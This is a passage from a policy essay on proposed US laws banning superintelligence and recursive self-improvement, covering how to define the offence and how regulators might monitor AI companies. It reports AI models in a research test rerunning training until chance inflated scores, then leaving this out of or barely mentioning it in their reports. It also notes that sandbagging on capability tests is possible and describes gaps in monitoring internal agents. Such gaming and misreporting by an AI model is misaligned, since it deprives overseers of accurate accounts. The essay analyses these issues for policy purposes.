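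One argument against a halt is based on national interest. If advanced AI brings military, economic and intelligence advantages, and an accident is equally likely whichever country leads, an American government would prefer to lead. If it stopped and China did not, Americans would lose the advantages and still face the same risk of an accident.

In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in AI (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On that estimate, a one-year halt in the United States would put it three to six months behind, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they rely on American advances.

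The administration has also argued that compulsion is unnecessary. On 20 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said on Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026) reports that Kratsios thought the government already had the tools it needed. On 19 September, Trump promised to do nothing that might stifle AI and announced an "AI Force" to coordinate responses if AI got out of control.

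Kratsios's suggestion is hard to reconcile with the race against China, because it would protect the US lead only if most of the companies ignored it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported slowing down. If all four companies took the advice and stopped, the United States would lose about as much of its lead as it would under a ban.

Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) described the White House in late September as "lonely" in insisting that AI development speed up without government ground rules. Trump's position softened slightly in November, but it is hard to say by how much. On 19 November he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing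 "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first wording would also rule out strong American laws, but the second might not.

The next day Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs, 2026). Neither government has published the details. Trump no longer treats every shared limit as a concession to China, though he has not endorsed a ban or a halt.

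Supporters of a pause reply that a country wins the race only if it can control what it builds. If the first superintelligent system escaped its developers' control, Americans would gain little from having built it. Two countries that both believed this would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib suggests that they might be in a stag hunt instead. Suppose each country gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Each country should then hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race if it does not. The national-interest argument still counts against stopping alone, but it favours a mutual halt that each side can verify.

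Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, cites the rivalry with China as a reason to pause. Speaking personally in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants companies to stop algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system during the intelligence explosion, which would make an American lead worth much less. American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

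A pause can also be conditional. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would end it if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing its lead. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI-safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), proposes a similar pause for a single company, which would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if nobody followed.

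A condition like this limits the possible loss. If the United States had a six-month lead, a three-month trial would leave it about three months ahead even if China ignored the trial. But a government or company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were slowing down, and Irving admits that companies are not used to acting on such evidence. The Sanders bill has no such condition, since its pause ends when an American department is ready, whatever China does.

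How much a country would lose by stopping also depends on what gives it a lead in AI. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) describes the view that AI resembles electricity or cars, so that a country leads through infrastructure and wide adoption more than by having the best model. On that view, a construction halt would set a country back more than a pause in frontier research, because it would restrict infrastructure.

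### Who would control the controllers

Opponents also object to the agency that would decide who may build advanced AI. In October 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have similarly dismissed the AI companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving.

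A licensing requirement can protect large companies from competition even without a conspiracy. Suppose the audits, lawyers and security needed to get a licence cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. The larger company may therefore welcome a requirement that its smaller rival cannot afford to meet.

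Sanders and Casar would exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations from their pause, but the exemption would not cover every small company. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the run and then have to deal with the same federal department as OpenAI.

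The department could also become a source of political power. An official who can refuse a charter can pressure a company over matters unrelated to safety, such as its models' output about the president. Progressives who trust an agency designed by Sanders might not trust it under a Trump appointee. If the agency inspected private use, it would also raise concerns about surveillance.

Kokotajlo answers that power will become more concentrated if governments do nothing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he imagines one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems. About ten artificial minds would then make almost every important decision, and whoever controlled them would not need other people. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act share this fear. Sanders's Senate office says the bill is meant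 to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control.

Both dangers can be real, and a badly designed agency could combine them by giving a few companies official permission to become that powerful. The objection is strongest against systems such as Khanna's and Amodei's, in which officials would approve some frontier research and block the rest. A flat ban on superintelligence would leave officials less room for favouritism, because no company would get a licence to build it.

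A construction halt would need no licensing agency at first, but it could still help the largest companies. They could keep using the data centres they already own, but new competitors could not build their own and would have to rent computers, perhaps from a rival.

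## Whether the law can define recursive self-improvement

To ban recursive self-improvement, Congress would have to distinguish it from ordinary uses of AI in research. The leading companies have already handed so much of their research to AI that almost any definition would ban some of their current work and allow the rest.

### How much AI research is automated

In a 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still direct and review the work, and more code does not mean a proportional increase in progress. The company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

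Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is closer to what a ban would target, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" can mean several things. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic has also said that people make less than 10 per cent of decisions about the direction of the research, which would mean that AI makes more than 90 per cent of them. This could be consistent with the 26 per cent estimate, because the two figures measure different things.

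The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on staffing, training compute, AI use and the test scores of released and unreleased models. They measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

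The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

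*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 per cent estimate, the figure that matters most to a law about AI improving AI.

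Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration.

Two tests in October measured research ability more directly, with results that seem to conflict. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. A model that matched an expert's score with half the experimental compute counted as twice as good as the expert.

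Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, so each problem had only a few human attempts, and the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no such acceleration. The models have mainly become much quicker at reaching good results, and other people chose all the problems they worked on.

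*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of chip time each, and told them to invent something better. It compared their methods with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of that technique's gain, but it also slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not help.

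Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short of the original result, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. The test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye call the results early. Together, the two tests suggest that AI can search very efficiently for answers to a well-chosen problem but is much less reliable at producing a new method from start to finish. Whether that amounts to "automating" AI research depends on which part of the work the law refers to.

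### The precursor clause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies on a list of six precursor characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, rather than defining recursive self-improvement.

The phrase "could lead to" sets no minimum probability. Skill at mathematics or a better memory could lead to superintelligence. The list of six abilities narrows the clause if a court treats it as complete, but if the six are only examples, a prosecutor could add others. Even if the list is complete, a company might argue that its system has a listed ability but could not lead to superintelligence.

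The characteristic closest to recursive self-improvement is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI R&D. Reason accepts that it is debatable whether the doubling in METR's report counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But "automate" has no such qualifier, so the magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw present systems.

This is right if automating part of the research is enough. But the clause would then also cover much older programs that search automatically for the best training settings, which nobody considers dangerous, and the bill could apply to almost every serious AI developer. If a system has to automate the whole process, the clause might cover no existing model, and therefore no developer, since Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still "far from automating AI R&D".

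"Greatly" is no easier to apply, because the size of the acceleration depends on what the court measures. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's abilities depend on both training compute and the quality of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

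Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of their product. To make two to three times as much progress with the same compute, researchers would then have to do about four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times as much work.

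Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, which seems to agree with the estimate but may be weak evidence for it. METR (2026), in a review of the company's February risk report, found a similar staff survey weak because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging such things. A court could therefore hear, on the same evidence, that AI has accelerated research twofold or tenfold.

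The best reply to Reason is that the sponsors want the clause to cover existing systems. In that case the clause is broad on purpose, and Reason's objection is to the policy itself. That policy would deprive other programmers of useful models, because the skills that help a model with AI research also help it with their work, and the bill forbids a company even to possess a model with those skills.

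*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its draft agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. Sanders and Casar could do the same by exempting models that existed on a certain date. But the exempt models could still do research, so the law would also have to restrict how companies used them.

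Supporters can also reply that officials could refine the wording later. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites Roman Yampolskiy's point that laws often regulate categories that need experts to interpret them. In federal drug law, for example, Congress wrote general categories, and officials add new substances to the lists. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could similarly publish research tests and the scores that would make a model illegal.

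For this to work, the bill would have to give the department clear power to define the offence, and the department would have to define it before anyone was prosecuted. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. If the ban took effect before the rules existed, a company would have to guess whether the models already on its computers were legal.

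### Five ways to write the offence

A clearer bill could define the offence by its outcome, the model's capability, the research activity, the share of work done without a human decision, or the compute spent on AI-run experiments. These definitions would treat the same project differently. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 changes to how it trains its models, test each one on a small model and rank the results. A researcher then looks at the ten best and approves them for the next large training run.

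| What the law forbids | What it catches | What it misses | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: AI speeds up progress beyond a set rate | Acceleration by any method | Self-improvement that is slow, or too recent to show in the figures | The pace of progress, and what it would be without AI |
| Capability: having a model that is too good at AI research | A dangerous model before anyone uses it | Large groups of weaker models | Scores on tests of research ability |
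| Activity: using AI for certain research tasks | The forbidden work, whatever model does it | Tasks outside the list, or under another name | What the agents did, and for what purpose |
| Share of decisions: letting AI do too much without a person | Research that runs by itself | Approval that is only a formality | The number of decisions, and who made each |
| Compute: AI-run experiments above a set size | Large research programmes | Efficient experiments, and ideas that need little testing | Operations used, and who ran the experiments |

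An outcome rule is based on the result people fear, and Anthropic already has one in its safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how hard it is for a company to apply such a threshold even to itself. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the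 private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

A company can handle this uncertainty by acting cautiously, but a prosecutor would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is weak evidence that a company exceeded a limit of 2. The verdict could also depend on how the law describes AI's causal role. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times as fast, so AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.6. The company would be close to the limit if the law banned any doubling to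 which AI contributed, but well below it if the law banned only AI itself doubling the pace.

Suppose each of the ten approved changes in the example cuts the compute needed for training by 3 per cent, so that together they cut it by 26 per cent. The project was illegal if the company's human researchers would have found five such changes in the same time, because the agents then doubled the pace, but legal if they would have found six. Nobody can rerun the month without the agents to find out how many the researchers would have found, and the company could not have known when it started.

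A capability rule gives a clearer answer beforehand, because the company can test the model before using it. OpenAI has such a threshold for "AI Self-Improvement", and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level. Yet The Decoder reports that the largest, Sol, did the later training of the smallest, Luna, by itself and with fairly loose instructions. Apparently, a model can train another model even if it falls below a company's threshold.

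Under a capability rule, the 200 changes would not matter. The company could legally let agents that scored below the limit propose and test any number of changes, but it would break the law by keeping agents that scored above it, even if they only answered customers' letters. Whether a model exceeded the limit could depend on the choice of test, since a model might beat the experts at designing experiments and still fail to invent a useful method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A company that risked losing its best model would have a strong reason to make it do badly on the test.

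An activity rule would forbid certain uses of AI, such as letting it choose and run experiments on how to train models, however good the model was. It would clearly cover the example, but it would also cover harmless work. Luna is smaller than the model that trained it, and a company can use a large model to train cheaper ones without producing a better successor. The rule would also have stopped Anthropic's project in April, in which agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

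Congress could exempt safety research, but methods that make models follow instructions more reliably often make them more useful too, so a company could describe much of its work as safety research. The company could also divide up the task by having its agents send their 200 proposals to a junior employee, who would start each test by pressing a key. OpenAI's staff use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. A list of forbidden tasks long enough to prevent such workarounds would forbid much of what AI researchers now do.

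A limit on the share of work done without a human decision is closest to the common idea of recursive self-improvement, in which people drop out of the process. But the share is hard to measure because it depends on what is counted. A person approved all ten changes that the company adopted, so the share could be zero. If the count includes the other 190 proposals, which the agents discarded by themselves, the share is 95 per cent. If proposing, testing and ranking each change count as separate decisions, the agents made 600 and the researcher made 10, so the share is 98 per cent.

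A law could specify one of these methods, but companies would then organise their work around it. If every decision counted equally, a company could have people make hundreds of trivial choices, such as what to call each experiment. Weighting decisions by importance would avoid this, but inspectors and companies would argue over the weights.

Compute is much easier to count. If each of the 200 tests takes 500 hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the tests take about 1.4 × 10^23 operations in total. If the project took a month, a limit of 10^23 operations a month on AI-run experiments would make it illegal, while a limit of 10^24 would allow it. Neither limit would affect ordinary users, who have nowhere near that much compute.

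But agents are learning to do more with less compute. If the efficiency Sherburn measured kept doubling every three months, an experiment that needed 10^23 operations would need only about 6 × 10^21 a year later. The legal limit would have to fall by a factor of 16 every year to stay equally strict. The trend may not stay this steep, but a fixed limit would weaken even if progress were much slower. A company could also spend most of its compute on the agents' reasoning and little on experiments, so the law would have to say whether both count toward the limit.

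### When a person only signs

Nominal human approval would weaken a rule based on activity or compute, as well as a limit on the share of decisions made by AI. If a law covers only experiments that AI "runs", a company can have an employee sign off on each one and say that the employee is in charge.

Some signatures represent real judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Fable 5 choose between pairs of proposals for AI-safety research. It agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They estimate that other human researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. A researcher who read all 200 proposals might therefore rescue some good ideas that the agents had discarded, but the researcher in the example sees only ten.

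Those ten may also look better than they are. Suppose none of the 200 changes helps, and random variation in training gives the test scores a standard deviation of half a point. The ten best will still score, on average, about one point higher than the existing method. A reviewer who trusted the report without rerunning the tests would approve ten useless changes.

In Epoch AI's test, both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye found the problem by going through the work in detail, and someone who only read and signed the reports would have missed it.

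The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a proper review takes one day per change, the ten finalists take two working weeks. If agents produced a new batch every week, the reviewer would fall further behind each time, and the company would be under pressure to accept quicker reviews. The reviewer may also have less to add as models improve. In an internal Anthropic test of choosing the next step in real research, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

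A law could require reviewers to have enough time, access to the full records and the power to refuse. Inspectors could also plant faulty changes among the real ones, as airport security services add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. If a reviewer approved 19 of 20 planted faults, the company could hardly claim that a person was in control. This test would be more useful than counting signatures because it would measure whether the review worked, but inspectors would need to work inside the company to run it.

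### Combining the definitions

The most workable offence would probably be defined by both an activity and an amount of compute. Congress could forbid companies to let AI choose and run experiments on training methods once those experiments used more than a set number of operations, whether or not a person approved the results. Companies could tell beforehand which projects were illegal, and a student using a coding assistant would not break the law. Capability tests and estimates of acceleration are too uncertain to prove a crime, but officials could use them to decide which companies to inspect and when to lower the limit.

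With a limit of 10^23 operations a month, this rule would prohibit the project with the 200 changes, regardless of the researcher's signature. That project is not recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, because people chose its goal and could have rejected every change, so the rule would prohibit far more than the strict definition covers. Congress could instead forbid only research that AI carries out with no real human control. Companies could then continue supervised projects, but the legality of each would depend on whether the supervision was genuine, which is the easiest part to fake.

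## Whether research inside AI companies can be monitored

If Congress made it illegal to let AI choose and run experiments on training methods above a certain amount of compute, a regulator enforcing the law would have to know which models a company has, which machines they run on, what they are working on and who directs them. AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes, but governments see very little of it.

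### Registering models and computer clusters

An inspector would need a complete list of the company's models, including unreleased ones, and of the clusters of linked chips that train and run them. No American regulator has such a list. The Biden administration ordered companies to report very large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model that reached the same ability with less compute could fall below that threshold. The risk summaries developers send to the state also need not list every model or describe what each one is doing.

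Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. That may be reasonable for a company, but without binding provisions an inspector has no commitment on internal use to enforce.

Companies sometimes disclose unreleased models voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers "Model 2", which was the company's most capable model in July although only its own staff used it. A compulsory register would need a rule for which versions count as separate models. Training produces many intermediate copies of a model, and a little extra training can change what a finished one can do, so a company could have hundreds of files to classify.

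Clusters are easier to register because other businesses have records of them, such as chip makers' sales records, cloud companies' rental contracts and utilities' meter readings. A regulator could use these to find a large cluster that a company had failed to declare, but would not learn which models were on it. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's planned agency would regulate the advanced chips that AI companies use. It might therefore collect such records.

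### Logs of internal use

When an employee or an AI agent uses a model, the company's servers can record the request, the answer, any commands the model ran and the account responsible, and the company holds these logs. Anthropic uses software to review its agents' activity afterwards and other controls to block some actions before they happen.

These systems detect dangerous behaviour rather than illegal research, so an agent that designed a better training method as instructed would not trigger an alarm. The same logs could help to enforce a ban, but someone would have to search them for evidence of banned research.

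The monitoring also has gaps. METR's researchers estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). An online discussion, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it has extended its after-the-fact review to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents. Covering most use may be enough to study how agents usually behave, but it is much less useful against a company that wants to break the law, because the company can do the illegal work where it isn't monitored.

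Even a company that wants to monitor itself can miss gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. A regulator that relied on company logs would be exposed to the same kinds of mistakes.

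Stanford Law School recommends logs that nobody can alter or delete. It also cites federal guidance explaining that good records are rare because logs are scattered across many systems and comprehensive monitoring is expensive. Khanna would punish employees who disable logging, but this would achieve little unless the law also specified what companies must log. Even complete logs may become harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

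### Accounting for compute: an illustrative example

The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to a company's chips, usually records how many chips each job used, for how long and under whose account. If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider also knows its total chip use. No regulator routinely receives either record, and Anthropic considers information about its compute commercially sensitive.

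In this example, whose figures are all invented, a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. In 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours, enough for about 10^26 operations. The company gives an inspector the following account of the month.

| Declared use | Chips | Chip-hours | What an inspector could infer from totals | What requires the content of the work |
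|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 40,000 | 28.8 million | Whether the run is as large as declared | Whether people or AI designed the training method |
| Serving customers | 35,000 | 25.2 million | Whether the compute fits the amount of text customers paid for | Whether the company's own agents did research through a customer account |
| Experiments | 15,000 | 10.8 million | The number and size of the jobs | What each job tested, and who chose it |
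| Agents working for staff | 7,000 | 5.0 million | Roughly how many agents were running | Whether they wrote product code or planned experiments |
| Idle or under repair | 3,000 | 2.2 million | Whether the chips used more electricity than idle ones should | What they were doing, if they were not idle |

Total chip-hours are useful for exposing large false statements. Suppose the company says it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text. That needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 4.2 million chip-hours, but the run used almost seven times as many. The inspector would know, without reading any code, that the company had left something out or used its chips very inefficiently.

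Electricity use provides another check. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the whole company needs about 200 megawatts, so 20,000 undeclared chips would add 40 megawatts, which would be easy to notice. But power use also varies with the type of job and the weather. An estimate from the meter that is accurate to within 2 per cent could miss 2,000 chips.

That margin is far too wide for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The limit in the earlier example, 10^23 operations a month on AI-run experiments, equals the output of about 96 chips, or 0.1 per cent of the company's total. The project in which agents tested 200 changes to a training method would use 100,000 chip-hours, less than 1 per cent of the compute declared for experiments, so an inspector who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect it.

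Raising the limit to 10^24 operations would not solve the problem, because that is still only about 1 per cent of the company's compute. A limit high enough to enforce from electricity bills would allow a great deal of automated research, and enforcing a lower one would require someone to look at individual jobs.

### Sorting AI research from other work

To tell what a job was for, an inspector would read the proposal behind it, the changes to the code, the results and the messages between the people or agents involved. Companies have most of these records, though often in separate systems. Anthropic presumably does some sorting of this kind already, since it estimates the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads.

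Inspectors could check a random sample of experiments instead of reading everything. If every experiment in the example took 500 chip-hours, the company would run 21,600 a month. If 200 of them were illegal and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of picking at least one illegal experiment. At two hours per experiment, the work would take 600 hours, or roughly a month for four people.

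This assumes that inspectors recognise every illegal job they examine. If they recognised only one in three, the chance of detecting a breach in any one month would fall to about 60 per cent. That might still deter a company, because a breach lasting three months would have about a 94 per cent chance of being discovered. Sampling fails if the illegal jobs are missing from the records, so inspectors would have to compare the scheduler's list with the chips and electricity in use.

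Even with honest records, an inspector may find it difficult to tell whether a computing job is for safety research or capability research, because both can use the same code, data and chips. The inspector would then have to judge the job's purpose from how the company used the result, which might not be clear until months later.

AI could help read the companies' records. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball writes that an organisation verifying AI companies' claims would probably need to use AI extensively. A rival's model would be more independent than the company's own, but the company would need to be sure that its rival would never see the records.

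Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a serious problem for rules that require a model to be safe. A limit on AI-run experiments is easier to check because it concerns what a company did, although the inspector still has to classify the work.

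### What outside evaluators have seen so far

Outside evaluators got much better access to AI companies during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study METR ran in those months of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic also gave METR non-public material for a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but said Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

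At the start of September, evaluators still depended heavily on what AI companies chose to tell them. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. The information and access were useful for judging what the model could do, but they would not have shown which projects Anthropic was using its models for.

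The clearest evidence that published reports are not enough comes from an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which compared the internal version of the August report with the public one. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the company was probably right that catastrophic risk was low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

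The three METR reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers found that the public account was too favourable without having to inspect the monitoring system, so a regulator with only that account would probably have made the same mistake as everyone else.

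On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A six-member METR team now works inside the company, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

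Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in certain categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

In its November assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for them to avoid helping its competitors. That concern is legitimate, but such redactions are a major obstacle to public scrutiny of a ban on self-improvement, because the strongest evidence of a breach would often be a new and valuable training method.

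A government inspector could see such evidence without publishing it. But prosecutors who wanted to use it in court would have to show it to the defence and persuade a judge to keep it from competitors. Congress would also have to decide whether to trust conclusions that most of its members could not check.

Evaluators may also be too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. However, 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Financial auditors, by contrast, depend on fees from the companies they audit.

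METR's later findings count against the strongest version of this criticism. METR said publicly that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July, an unwelcome conclusion for a company about to sell shares. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and as of mid-October OpenAI had not announced a plan to admit evaluators.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

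Governments have stationed inspectors inside dangerous businesses before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began doing so at power plants in the late 1970s, and its long-standing practice has been to keep at least two resident inspectors at each site. With more than 50 sites, that takes over 100 people. The resident inspectors have free access to the plant and can watch the operators at work, and specialists from regional offices also visit.

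Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February. The commission's inspector general later concluded that it had made that decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

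Large banks have many more examiners. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase, or roughly one for every 4,000 employees. That year some of the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information about the trades and that the examiners had failed to follow up warnings in reports they did receive.

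Supervisors can find a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them in time.

An AI company resembles a bank more than a nuclear plant, because the dangerous activity leaves traces mainly in computer records. But unlike METR, bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents and issue binding orders, and lying to them is a crime. If five frontier companies each needed as many inspectors as JPMorgan had, the government would need 325. Fewer might be enough, since AI companies have far fewer employees than a large bank, but their AI agents could soon produce more work than all the bank's employees.

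### Trade secrets, security and the shortage of inspectors

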